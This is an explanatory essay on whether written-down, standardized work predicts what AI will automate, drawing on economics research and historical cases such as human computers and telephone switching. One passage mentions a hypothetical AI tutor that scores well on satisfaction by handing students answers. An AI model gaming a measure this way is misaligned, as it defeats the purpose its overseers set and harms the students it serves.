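# Codified and documented work as a leading indicator of what AI will automate

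## What does it mean to codify work, and what would make it a leading indicator?

To codify work is to turn the know-how behind it into explicit rules, steps, examples or criteria that someone else can follow, as in recipes, repair manuals and call-center scripts. Some economists and forecasters hold that people first make a task regular, write it down and perhaps pay an outside firm to do it, and only later give it to a machine. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, recall a 1960 essay in which the economist Herbert Simon predicted the decline of routine jobs, arguing that computers do best at rule-based activities that are easy to specify in code. If something similar holds for artificial intelligence (AI), the work that people are writing down now is a leading indicator of the work that AI will do next. This is less obvious for current AI systems than it was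 for Simon's computers, because they learn from examples and can pick up tasks for which nobody has written the rules.

### A refund request, from habit to software

Imagine an employee at a small online boot shop who has handled refund requests for years and decides most of them in under a minute. He looks at the order date, the customer's past orders and a photograph of the soles, then pays or refuses. If a colleague asked for his rule, he would give one, but it would be incomplete. He might not mention that he distrusts photographs taken in bad light, or that he is more lenient in the week after Christmas. The missing parts are *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of driving, a skill that studying the theory of the motorcar cannot replace.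 In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor finds that this remark foretold much of the later history of computerization.

The employee may also keep a log of every refund he has paid. The log is *documentation*, a written record of the work, but a newcomer could not learn from it how to decide the next case. Codification starts when he writes down rules that a newcomer could use: a full refund within thirty days if the boots are unworn, half after that, and anything above $200 goes to the manager. The manager then turns the rules into a script, with the same questions in the same order, and requires everyone to follow it. This is *standardization*, which means having a task done the same way each time, whoever does it. The shop can then pay a support firm to answer the requests using the script, which is *outsourcing*. If the firm's staff work in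 another country, it is also *offshoring*.

Software comes last in this example, first as an ordinary program that refunds unworn boots returned within thirty days. The disputed cases come later because they need something more flexible. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the workflows that have been hard to automate with rules, because it involves judgment and exceptions. For such work it recommends an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out many steps with tools such as a browser or a customer database. The guide also advises builders to write the agent's instructions from the company's existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents.

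Those two pieces of advice conflict, because the agent is built from written rules, yet the company wants an agent where the written rules don't cover the work. A second OpenAI document, *Using reasoning for routine generation*, shows the same gap in practice. It converts help-center articles into routines that a model can execute, but the text still covers only part of the task. It has to add functions because human support staff can take actions and look up information that the articles do not contain.

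### Where the terms come apart

Real work seldom passes through these stages neatly. Biology laboratories, for example, have plenty of documentation but much less standardization. The New York Times (2026) described Transfyr, a start-up that films scientists at the bench and uses AI to describe each action they take. Although the scientists have years of training and follow written protocols, the company found them doing the same experiment in many different ways. A protocol that takes one researcher six hours may take another eight. One technician, known among her colleagues for experiments that work, was letting a reaction run for 120 seconds instead of the 90 in the protocol because she started her timer late. The error improved the result. She didn't know she was making it, so interviewing her would not have revealed it, but filming her did. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied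 tacit knowledge for half a century, told the newspaper he was optimistic about the method in molecular biology but skeptical about it in fields where scientists agree on far less.

Outsourcing can also leave much of the work tacit. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) uses investment banking as an example. Filling in financial models and checking due-diligence documents are largely standardized, but turning the results into advice takes a sense of which model to use and which anomaly to worry about. A company that hires a bank pays for both. Unlike the boot shop, it mostly cannot specify what it is buying. A contract with an outside firm is therefore evidence of codification only if the buyer could specify the work.

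A task can be highly codifiable and still require a lot of tacit knowledge. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), which sorts the tasks of social scientists, treats the two as separate dimensions. The refund script has explicit steps, but it works better when the person using it can tell when a customer is lying. Ide quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr as saying that no set of instructions is ever complete, because a complete set would cost too much to write. According to Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, Polanyi went further and thought that words, formulas and maps mean nothing without a reader's tacit knowledge.

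Kimble also separates two meanings of "tacit": know-how that nobody could put into words, and know-how that somebody could with effort. Economists have long complained that the term is used loosely, and Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, set out to write a skeptic's guide to it. The distinction matters for forecasting because know-how that only takes effort to write down will be documented once somebody has enough reason to do it, and a forecaster can watch for that documentation. Know-how that nobody can articulate will produce no such signal, even if a machine one day learns it from examples.

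For social reasons, some tasks may never fit a fixed rule. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) borrows a distinction from Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch between actions that people do the same way each time, which a machine can copy, and actions whose rules a social group keeps revising. Their example of the second kind is writing a genuine love letter. A template is easy to produce, but sending one defeats the purpose of the letter.

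*The Capability Transfer* (2026), a mathematical model of firms adopting AI, defines codified work in a way that would make this inquiry circular. It places each task on a scale of tacitness *x* from 0 to 1 and counts it as codified at time *t* if *x* ≤ *c<sub>t</sub>*. The threshold *c<sub>t</sub>*, the "codified frontier", is the share of the firm's tasks on which the AI tool performs at its full level without help from the user's skill. The tool's seller pushes this frontier outward over time for know-how that many firms share, whatever any one firm does. The definition may suit a model of a firm, but it cannot give early warning of automation, because a task counts as codified only when the tool already does most of it. To serve as an indicator, codification has to be something an observer can see apart from the tool's performance, such as a manual, a script, a checklist or a contract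 with a detailed specification. It is also a matter of degree, measured by how much of the task a competent newcomer could do acceptably from the written material.

### Automatable and automated

A task is *automatable* when a machine can do it well enough, and *automated* when a machine does it. Measures differ on what counts as well enough. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) assesses whether available technology can do a substantial share of a task at sufficient quality, reliability and effective cost. Other measures leave out cost, which changes the results greatly. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) found that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take forty years to reach 10%.

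The best-known estimate in this field led to the same confusion. In 2013 Osborne and Frey estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation, meaning that they could be automated "from a technological capabilities point of view" over an unspecified number of years. They wrote at the time that they made no attempt to estimate how many would actually be automated, but many readers took the figure as a forecast of mass unemployment.

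*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) distinguishes four layers: what AI can do, what vendors have built into usable tools, what workers use, and what workers have delegated by building AI into a set routine. Each layer lies roughly inside the one before. Reaching the last layers can require a firm to change more than its software. In interviews for *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026), people at 58 companies that use Anthropic's Claude models said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces.

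Forecasters therefore have to specify which outcome they are predicting. "AI will take over refund handling by the end of 2028" could be right about what AI can do even if the boot shop doesn't use it. Codification might also predict only one of these outcomes. For example, a detailed script could make a task easier for a model to perform, but the shop might be happy with its cheap contractor and change nothing.

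### What a leading indicator has to do

A *leading indicator* is something observable that changes before an outcome and helps predict it. The idea comes from the study of business cycles, where economists have spent decades working out which statistics fall before a recession begins. Their standards apply fairly well to work, and under them codification must meet four requirements to count as a leading indicator.

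To be a leading indicator, codification has to happen noticeably before automation. Gyomai and Guidetti (2012), in *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*, class a statistic as coincident if it turns within two months of the economy, and as leading only if it turns earlier. This distinction matters for *agent skills*, a new kind of file containing written procedures that an AI agent loads for a type of task. Lee and colleagues matched roughly 888,000 of these files to descriptions of job tasks, and suggest that they may serve as an early indicator of where AI is beginning to reshape work. They would be early compared with employment statistics, but they are probably coincident with automation itself, since people write them in order to hand tasks over. The files also all come from one collection, made in July 2026, so they cannot show whether codification came first.

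To be a leading indicator, codification has to distinguish the tasks that machines take over from those they do not. A codified task that no machine takes over within the forecast period is a *false positive*. The opposite error is a task that a machine takes over although nobody codified it. Gyomai and Guidetti reject candidate statistics that make either kind of error, by signaling turning points that never occur or missing ones that do.

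The *lead time*, here the interval between a task's codification and its automation, has to be short and stable enough to use. The OECD aims for average leads of six to nine months with little variation. Someone choosing a career could use a much longer lead, but not one that varies from two years for one task to eighty for another. Simon's prediction about routine jobs was correct but, as Osborne and Frey point out, had no timeline. The right indicator may also depend on how far ahead one needs to look. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) found that the gap between the ratio of credit to national income and its usual level gave the best warning at long horizons, while the burden of debt payments did better at short ones.

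Finally, codification has to add information to what a forecaster already knows from other sources, such as AI test scores or records of current use. This is hard to establish because the measures in this field are partly built from one another. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a study of how researchers score occupations, notes that Anthropic's measure of how much people use AI for each task draws partly on earlier ratings of which tasks AI could speed up. A task in the lowest class of those ratings cannot score above zero through use alone, so some of the agreement between the ratings and the usage figures comes from how the usage measure was built. A codification score could have the same problem if raters judged how codified a task is by imagining whether a computer could do it.

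### Three claims that need separate evidence

The view that codification gives early warning of automation contains three claims: that codification comes before automation, that it helps cause automation, and that it is a better predictor than other signals of which tasks machines will take over. People who hold the view tend not to separate these claims, but each can be true while the others are false.

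Suppose the boot shop grows until it receives ten thousand refund requests a month. That volume makes it worth both writing a script and buying software, and the script comes first because it is cheap. The theory predicts this order, but the software might have arrived on the same day even if nobody had written a script. Dated histories of many such shops would therefore establish the order without showing whether the scripts led to the software. Testing for cause requires a comparison, ideally of the same task with and without a written procedure.

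If the shop had never had a script, it might write its first full procedure in the week it sets up an AI agent, because the agent needs instructions. Codification would then help cause the automation, but it would come too late to be a useful warning.

Even if codification comes before automation and helps cause it, it may not predict which tasks will be automated. If large firms have written procedures for nearly all their office work, those procedures will cover nearly every office task, whether or not it is automated. A historian who looks only at automated tasks will find that nearly all were codified, but will miss the false positives. To find those, a study would have to include codified tasks that people still do.

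An indicator can also predict well without causing what it predicts, as a barometer does with storms, but such a link may fail without warning. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, observes that the performance of any single business-cycle indicator varies with the causes that dominate in a given period. Gyomai and Guidetti require an economic justification for a statistic as well as an observed lead. Codification may have tracked automation for decades because older software could run only on explicit rules. If so, its record would look excellent until machines began to learn from examples, and a forecaster who knew only that record would have no reason to expect the link to fail.

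## Why would written-down work be easier to automate?

The oldest answer is that ordinary software can only follow rules, so someone has to work out the rules before anyone can write the program. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) built an influential account of computerization on this point. It calls a task *routine* if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Such machines go back at least to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions punched onto cards. A task is *nonroutine* if people don't understand its rules well enough to write them in code. In 2003 the examples were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal check.

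Their model of production is *Q* = (*L<sub>R</sub>* + *C*)<sup>1−*a*</sup> × *L<sub>N</sub>*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *Q* is output, *L<sub>R</sub>* is routine labor, *L<sub>N</sub>* is nonroutine labor, *C* is computer capital and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The formula adds computers to routine labor, so either can replace the other. It multiplies that sum by nonroutine labor, with exponents on both, so cheaper computers make an hour of nonroutine work more valuable. As computer prices fall, the industries with the most routine work should therefore buy the most computers and cut the most routine labor.

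Autor and his co-authors tested this by combining job descriptions from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, mainly in industries that were computerizing quickly. In the 1960s, before most of these industries had computers, the changes in routine work were small and statistically insignificant. Their model accounts for 60% of the estimated shift in demand toward college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

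This is good evidence that computers took over rule-governed work, but weaker evidence about written-down work. The definition covers any rule a programmer could write, whether or not the employer had written it down first. The boot shop's thirty-day limit was routine in this sense even while it existed only in one employee's head. A written script would have saved the programmer from having to find the rule. Finding the rules might take an afternoon for a boot refund, but it could be most of the work of automating an insurance claim.

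### Tasks that come apart from the job

Levy and Murnane (2005), in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, set two conditions for a computer to replace a person in processing information. People must be able to put the information into a form a computer can use, and they must be able to express the processing as rules. Issuing boarding passes at an airport kiosk meets both conditions. Levy and Murnane listed the kiosk's rules in an interview with Bautz (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*. The kiosk reads the number on the passenger's credit card and looks for a matching reservation. If there is none, it rejects the request. If there is one, it checks whether the passenger has a seat, shows the free seats if they don't, and completes the transaction.

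The kiosk does only a small part of a desk agent's job. It takes a card number, issues a boarding pass and sends anyone with an unusual problem to the desk. Because the rules fix what goes into the task and what comes out, the airline can separate it from the rest of the agent's work. MIT's telephone line restricted its input in the same way, using a synthetic voice to ask callers for the first and last name of the person they wanted. Software could match a name to the directory, but it would have had trouble with a request for someone in physics whose name might be Smith. Simon noticed in 1960 that an employer can control a task's surroundings instead of building a more flexible machine.

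A task that can be broken into clear steps can also be moved to another country. Levy and Murnane argue that the less a task relies on tacit knowledge, the easier it is to explain without misunderstanding and to monitor. Boeing could use machine tools in China, Japan and Italy because its design software gave them exact instructions, and Boeing knew the parts would fit at final assembly. Levy and Murnane consider a call-center job codified when on-screen scripts contain everything the operator needs to know, and companies were sending such jobs abroad. Overseas accountants and programs such as TurboTax were preparing basic tax returns.

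On this account, offshoring and automation have a common cause, but neither has to come first. According to Bautz, the two economists' book makes a stronger claim, that computers would eventually have replaced many of the jobs then moving overseas. Yet in their call-center example, offshoring and automation happened at the same time. Workers in India read moderately complex scripts, while speech-recognition software handled simpler ones, such as a request for a check from a Charles Schwab account. A job's move abroad was a sign that it had usable rules, but some jobs with usable rules were automated without moving abroad first.

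### Results that are cheap to check

An employer who cannot tell good work from bad has little reason to trust a machine with it. The boot shop's manager can check fifty refunds against a written policy in a few minutes, but without the policy she would have to think through each case again. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy with artificial general intelligence in which a firm can safely hand over a task only if AI does it for less than a worker's wage and a person can verify the result within the firm's budget for checking. Verification costs more the longer a mistake takes to show. A compiler finds a coding error in milliseconds, but it may take years to find out that a venture-capital investment was bad.

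They conclude that the important distinction is now between work that people can measure and work that they cannot, rather than between routine and nonroutine work. If so, a written standard for the result may matter more than a written method. Code that has to pass a set of tests has such a standard even if nobody has described how to write it. The boot shop, by contrast, could have a long script for calming angry customers and no good way to tell whether it works.

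A written standard can also fail to measure what the work is meant to achieve. Catalini and colleagues imagine an AI tutor that earns high satisfaction scores by giving students the answers. The tutoring succeeds on the school's chosen measure, but the students learn less.

### Records to learn from

When every support agent asks the same questions in the same order, their recorded calls become comparable examples, each with an outcome attached. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports that AI firms often ask a client for recordings of its best performers, so that the model can copy how those people solve problems and talk to customers. A call-center study found that advice from a model built this way made less skilled workers more productive. Office software can also record an employee clicking through applications and copying data between forms, then build a program that repeats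 the steps.

Data for training models to do people's work is plentiful. Cullen and her co-authors cite a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of American firms reported monitoring their workers in some way, and 75% reported collecting data through surveillance tools. A recording contains things that the script leaves out, such as the pause before an agent offers a discount, so it can teach a model tacit skills. A company may have years of recordings without a decent manual. The model learns from these recorded examples, though standardization makes them easier to compare.

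### A contract that already has a price

The remaining reason is commercial. In *Services*, Julien Bek, an investor at the venture-capital firm Sequoia, advises founders of AI companies to start with work that their customers already outsource. The customer already accepts having outsiders do this work, has a budget for it, and is used to buying a finished result. The AI company then replaces a supplier, which is a "vendor swap", rather than employees, which is a "reorg". His example is Crosby, a start-up that began with non-disclosure agreements, which are well defined and which most companies already send to outside lawyers.

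TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Julien Bek* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reports that Sierra, a Sequoia portfolio company, charges $5 for each customer-support ticket it resolves, against a benchmark of $20 for a human agent. Bek is an investor making the case for the kind of company his firm backs, and the essay estimates market sizes but doesn't count contracts that have moved from people to AI. Most large companies negotiate seriously only with their top 20% of suppliers, and Bek sees an opening for AI in dealing with the rest. That example fits the theory badly because there is no contract to replace and no budget.

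A contract makes the customer more likely to use a machine that can already do the task, so it affects whether firms automate the task, not whether a machine can do it. Bek has a different explanation for what AI can do. He separates "intelligence", which means following rules, however complex, from "judgement", which takes experience and taste. He expects work that now takes judgement to become intelligence work as AI companies gather data on what good judgement looks like.

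### The codifier's curse

Catalini and colleagues have a formal version of that last idea. They call it the *codifier's curse*: experts who apply their know-how to AI systems produce the data that lets the next systems do without them. The equation for the growth of knowledge is

*K̇<sub>total</sub>* = *δ*(*A* + *K<sub>IP</sub>*)(*T<sub>nm</sub>* + *T<sub>m</sub>*)<sub>R&D</sub> + *βT<sub>nm</sub>*

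The left side is the growth rate of the total stock of knowledge, *A* + *K<sub>IP</sub>*. The subscript R&D restricts the time in the brackets to research and development. The values below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Public knowledge, such as published papers | 80 |
| *K<sub>IP</sub>* | A firm's private knowledge, such as its data and logs of unusual cases | 20 |
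| *δ* | Productivity of research | 0.1 |
| *T<sub>nm</sub>* | Share of human time spent on work that nobody can yet measure, such as steering and correcting AI | 0.30, of which 0.05 is research |
| *T<sub>m</sub>* | Share of human time spent on measurable work | 0.40, of which 0.15 is research |
| *β* | Capture rate: how efficiently digital systems record what experts do | 10 |

The first term on the right side is deliberate innovation, which adds 0.1 × 100 × 0.20 = 2. The second is the knowledge the system extracts from experts as they work, which adds 10 × 0.30 = 3. For instance, every time a lawyer corrects a model's draft, the correction becomes a training example. Knowledge therefore grows from 100 to 105 in a year, and more than half of the growth comes from people doing their ordinary work.

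In the model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and total knowledge. Suppose the complexity is 21,000, computing power stays at 10, and a worker does the task for $20.50. At the start of the year, knowledge is 100, so AI would cost 21,000 / (10 × 100) = $21 and the worker keeps the task. By the end of the year, knowledge is 105, so AI costs 21,000 / (10 × 105) = $20 and the firm switches. Without the experts' own corrections, innovation would have raised knowledge only to 102, and AI would have cost $20.59, slightly more than the worker.

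Experts may sell their knowledge to an AI company even when they would all be better off refusing. For example, a company might offer two tax lawyers $30,000 each to correct its model's answers. Each set of corrections makes the model a better competitor and costs each lawyer $20,000 in later income. If only one accepts, she gains $10,000 and the other loses $20,000. If both accept, each loses $10,000. Whatever the other does, a lawyer is $10,000 better off accepting, so both accept and end up poorer than if both had refused. Catalini and his co-authors compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that experts across the world cannot coordinate a refusal, and that few know anything a rival couldn't sell instead.

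Cullen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result in their model, in which informed workers hold back what they know. The results differ because the employer in this model cannot see what a worker knows and so cannot pay for it specifically. A worker who shares gets nothing extra now and has a weaker bargaining position later. When workers can sell their own data, they share everything, but if their knowledge is interchangeable, competition between them leaves them with none of the gains from AI.

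There is some evidence that people hold back knowledge that AI could learn from. Cullen and her co-authors showed videos about AI to 1,039 American workers. Those whose video explained that surveillance data can train AI to do their work were more likely to say they would withhold documentation. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals completed a simulated task from their field, and an AI model turned their answers into a reusable skill. Most agreed to share it, but agreement was lower among those asked about sharing with AI systems (23 of 30) than among those asked about sharing with other professionals (30 of 31). The sample is small and nobody's job was at stake.

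*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) asks why software developers would teach systems that might replace them, and points out that writing knowledge down also helps the developer and the team. A stronger test is under way at a large consulting firm, where employees can train AI "coworkers" on their own knowledge. Half of the employees receive recognition and promotion opportunities for the coworkers they create. Cullen registered the trial in *Creating AI Coworkers*, and it runs until July 2027.

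For a forecaster, *β* is the weak point of the equation. The model treats it as a property of recording technology, but these experiments suggest that it also depends on what workers choose to reveal. If workers withhold the most when they expect to be replaced, some of the tasks about to be automated will have the least documentation.

### Simplicity as the common cause

Easy tasks may be both the first that people write down and the first that machines can do, in which case writing a task down does not itself make it easier to automate. The call-center example fits this explanation well, since both kinds of call had scripts and software took over the simpler ones. Some measures of tacit knowledge don't separate how easy a task is from whether it is written down. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) gives its lowest rating for tacit knowledge to tasks that need little training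 and that entry-level workers can do by following clear procedures. If such tasks are automated early, the reason could be that they are easy or that they have clear procedures.

Researchers can separate the effects of simplicity and codification by comparing tasks that are equally hard for people, judged by training time or error rates, but differ in whether they have written procedures. The tasks with procedures will be automated sooner if codification matters too, but the procedures will make no difference if simplicity explains everything.

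Hard tasks with explicit rules are the most useful cases for testing whether codification predicts automation better than simplicity does. Sequoia's Bek mentions medical billing, where staff translate clinical notes into roughly 70,000 standard codes. Levy and Murnane describe a janitor making sense of an unfamiliar room, which takes little schooling but which nobody could reduce to rules. If the tasks that are simplest for people were automated first, the janitor's would go before billing, whereas codification predicts the reverse. This pair would not be enough to settle the question because only one of the tasks is physical, so a fair test needs many pairs within office work.

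### Codification as part of the plan to automate

Causation may also run the other way, with firms writing down work because they have already decided to automate it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes a process for this. Engineers interview experts, study existing scripts and collect scattered policies, then extract what an AI agent needs: the purpose of an action, its steps, its tools and its limits. The result is not meant for human readers. Catalini and colleagues similarly suggest that firms in complex fields often create private data as a first step toward automation, since the expense would otherwise be hard to justify.

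Firms may document work because they already plan to automate it, or documentation may itself make automation easier. Researchers could test these explanations by checking when and why firms wrote their procedures. If firms document work because they plan to automate it, documentation should surge after a firm approves an automation project, and manuals in firms with no such project should not predict later automation. If documentation itself makes automation easier, procedures written for unrelated reasons should also lead to earlier automation. For example, a firm might have written them because a regulator required it or an experienced employee was about to retire. A researcher could compare branches of one company where the expert happened to retire early with branches where the expert stayed.

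### Learning without written rules

The most serious difficulty is that machines can learn from examples. Some already did when Levy and Murnane distinguished *deductive* rules, which follow from the logic of a task, from *inductive* rules, which a statistical model estimates from past cases. The American mortgage company Fannie Mae had used a large sample of past loans to estimate how fourteen items on an application predicted default. Its software then scored new applications with a rule that no loan officer had written. In a 2003 footnote, Autor and colleagues noted that neural networks had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Their two examples of nonroutine work were reading handwriting and driving in city traffic, both of which machines have since learned to do, largely from recorded examples.

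Ide quotes Polanyi's description of how an apprentice learns by watching a master, picking up even rules that the master does not know. Current models may do something similar with text. *The Relic Condition* (2026) reports on AI systems that use particular scholars' published work to reconstruct how they reason, even though the scholars had not written instructions for doing so. The systems mostly recover what Collins calls *relational* tacit knowledge, which experts could state but have had no reason to. He distinguishes it from bodily skills and from knowledge that belongs to a whole community, both of which are harder to extract.

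Written guidelines are a middle course between writing rules and only collecting examples. *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert* (2026) describes an agent built from the knowledge of experts in data visualization and simulation. Their if-then rules went directly into code. Other advice, such as using dashed lines for variables that had not settled to a stable value, depended on context and did not reduce to simple rules, so the agent received it as guidelines. These guidelines still helped, but the software of 2003 could not have used them.

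*The Capability Transfer* describes automation in two phases. AI tools first reduce the need for people who do codified work. After training on the judgment of people who do tacit work, the tools begin to replace them too. If this is right, the existence of manuals could be a good predictor of which work is automated in the first phase, but would be of almost no use in predicting the second.

To test whether written procedures themselves make work easier to automate, a researcher could sort tasks by whether they have such procedures and whether there are plentiful records of people doing them. If records are enough, tasks with records but no written procedure will be automated about as early as tasks with both, and tasks with only a procedure will lag. If written procedures help on their own, tasks with only a procedure should be automated sooner than tasks with neither. Standardized office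 work usually has both, so the informative cases are unusual ones, such as a laboratory technique that a company has filmed in detail but no protocol describes accurately, or an emergency procedure that a power plant has written out in full but never used.

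## Did codification come first in earlier waves of automation?

Historians can often date both the written procedures and the machines in earlier waves of automation, so these cases can test the claim that codification comes first. In scientific calculation, printed instructions preceded the machines by more than a century, which fits the claim well. Telephone switching fits it badly. For the office and factory work that rich countries sent abroad from the 1990s, researchers measured how routine each occupation was but not when anyone wrote its procedures down.

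### Human computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, describes how Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, hired computers from 1767 to produce the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of tables for navigation at sea. They worked at home and were paid by the piece, often with help from relatives. Maskelyne sent them written rules, which he called precepts, and printed forms that divided each calculation into steps. The forms also showed when to look up a value and which of fourteen books of tables to use.

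These instructions were good enough for a beginner. In 1838, seventeen-year-old Edwin Dunkin started work at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, calculating positions of Mercury on similar forms. He had very little instruction, but he studied the worked examples for a while, and by evening the older computers were complimenting him on his progress.

The French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work much more finely. In 1791 he took on the job of calculating about 200,000 logarithms, to at least fourteen decimal places, as a monument to the new metric system. He had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the general formulas. Seven or eight "algebraicists" turned the formulas into numbers that could be added and subtracted. Seventy or eighty workers, who knew only elementary arithmetic,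 then did all the adding and subtracting twice to catch mistakes.

De Prony's mathematicians used the method of differences, which is easiest to see with square numbers:

| Number | Square | Difference from previous square | Difference between differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |

The last column is always 2, so someone who doesn't know how to square a number can extend the table by adding 2 to 9, which gives 11, and then adding 11 to 25, which gives 36. Logarithms are less regular, but over a short stretch a formula of this kind comes close enough. Once an algebraist had worked out the starting values, the worker needed only to add and subtract.

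In 1822 the English mathematician Charles Babbage proposed that machinery could replace de Prony's lowest tier, leaving people only to copy down the results. De Prony had noticed that the workers with the most limited intelligence produced the sheets with the fewest errors, an observation Babbage liked to repeat. Babbage reasoned that if people could do the work so well without thinking, a machine could do it too. He designed the Difference Engine to do this work.

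Babbage was right that machines could do the work, but they were very slow to take it over. His engine never became more than a party entertainment. A French businessman, Thomas de Colmar, invented a sturdier calculator, the Arithmometer, in 1820, but only 500 were sold between 1821 and 1865. Calculating machines came into wide use in the 1870s, and even then the insurance companies that bought most of them complained that they broke down often and took considerable dexterity to operate. The *Nautical Almanac* got its first large adding machine around 1930. According to a 1933 survey of calculating machines, scientists still mostly calculated in their heads, with pen, paper and printed tables.

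The lead time depends heavily on which dates one picks. De Prony's project preceded the invention of a machine that worked reasonably well by 29 years, and the wide use of such machines by about 80 years. Maskelyne's forms preceded the adding machine in the same organization by about 160 years. A prediction in 1791 that machines would take over calculation within fifty years would have been a false positive.

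The wait occurred because the machines were hard to build, expensive and unreliable. There was already demand for them, since the *Almanac* and other large calculating projects badly needed help. A forecaster could not have learned from Maskelyne's printed forms when metalworkers would be able to make dependable gears. The idea of mechanizing arithmetic did not depend on the division of labor, since Blaise Pascal was trying to sell a calculating machine in the 1640s.

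### The people who wrote the steps

Daston thinks the middle tier of de Prony's pyramid deserves more attention than the bottom one. The algebraicists in that tier wrote the procedures, breaking difficult formulas into steps that somebody with no mathematics could follow. Demand for this work grew as calculation spread through observatories, railways and insurance offices.

The work of preparing instructions grew again when the machines arrived. Before then, the superintendent of the *Almanac* could tell one experienced human computer to "Do the Moon Transit", and four or five months later the pages would be ready for the printer. With machines, six or seven people shared the same job and worked from 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Leslie Comrie, the superintendent, told the Admiralty that preparing work for the machines and their operators now took 20 or 30% of the total effort.

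Codification was not always complete before the machines arrived. The *Almanac* had used written procedures since 1767, but in 1930 a skilled human computer still did much of the lunar calculation in his head, and nobody wrote it out in full until there was a machine to do it. The old procedures would not have suited the machines anyway, because the machines multiplied differently from people and from one model to the next. Georges Bolle, who ran the accounts of a French railway, gave the motto of the period as "First organize, then mechanize", but he meant organizing for the machines. He considered everything from the numbering of freight categories to the use of all forty-five columns on a punched card.

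Employment numbers alone would also have misled a forecaster. Daston suggests that machines may have increased the number of human calculators. Comrie wanted to lease a Hollerith machine, which tabulated punched cards, to calculate positions of the Moon. He put the cost at £607, against £500 a year for the old method. Much of the difference was wages for the young women who would punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards. He expected the gains to come later, and the new methods eventually proved at least 20% cheaper.

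The savings came partly from replacing well-paid outside workers with junior staff. The outside workers, who included retired staff, clergymen and teachers, had done much of the *Almanac*'s calculation, often at home. The machines were too expensive to leave the office, and the junior staff who ran them needed supervision, so the work moved back inside. Outsourcing came before automation here, as the theory predicts, but so long before that it would have been useless as a warning.

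### The telephone switchboard

Connecting a telephone call seems much easier to automate than calculating an astronomical table. An operator saw a light on the switchboard, asked the caller for a number and plugged a wire into the right socket. At busy times, some operators connected 800 to 1,000 calls an hour. In 1889, only eleven years after the first American telephone exchange opened, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this. Each turn of the caller's dial sent electrical pulses that moved a series of selectors until they completed the circuit.

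AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why the change took almost ninety years from the invention of automatic switching.

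It is unclear from their history when operators' work was codified. They cite an official 1917 AT&T list of operators' duties, such as "Do toll work" and "Do directory work". Automation followed that list by two years in Norfolk and 61 years on Santa Catalina. But the list came 28 years after Strowger's invention, and it names the duties without explaining how to perform them. AT&T probably gave its operators written rules much earlier. The company had also been testing automatic equipment since the early 1900s, so the 1917 list could not have given early warning to anyone who followed the industry.

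Limits of the technology partly explain the first part of the delay. In early trials, AT&T found that automatic equipment was no cheaper or better than a good operator. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that another problem was that operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did. Operators timed calls and wrote the tickets used for billing. They helped customers who did not know a number or had trouble with their line. The telephones, directories and prices were all designed for calls answered by an operator.

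Before dial telephones, a caller in a city with several exchanges gave the operator the name of the exchange followed by four digits. Callers could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits to let them dial the first three characters of the exchange's name. This solution did not depend on how well anyone understood the operator's job, but Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might have been impossible without it.

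They also present a mathematical model of the problem. In a simplified notation, suppose a business activity such as billing consists of two tasks, call switching and one other. Its cost is

cost = 1 − *sk* − *m*

where *k* is the number of the two tasks that a machine does, *s* is the saving from each, and *m* is the benefit of doing both tasks by the same method. The firm gets *m* only when people do both or machines do both. Let *s* be 0.10 and *m* be 0.15, which are invented values. If people do everything, the cost is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. If the firm automates call switching alone, it saves 0.10 but loses the benefit of matching methods, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 1 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.65.

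In this example, the machine switches calls better than a person, but a firm that installed it and changed nothing else would lose money. Automating only that task does not pay whenever *m* is larger than *s*. Automating everything might pay, but the firm would have to buy a machine for every task, so it may wait until the machines improve or the market grows.

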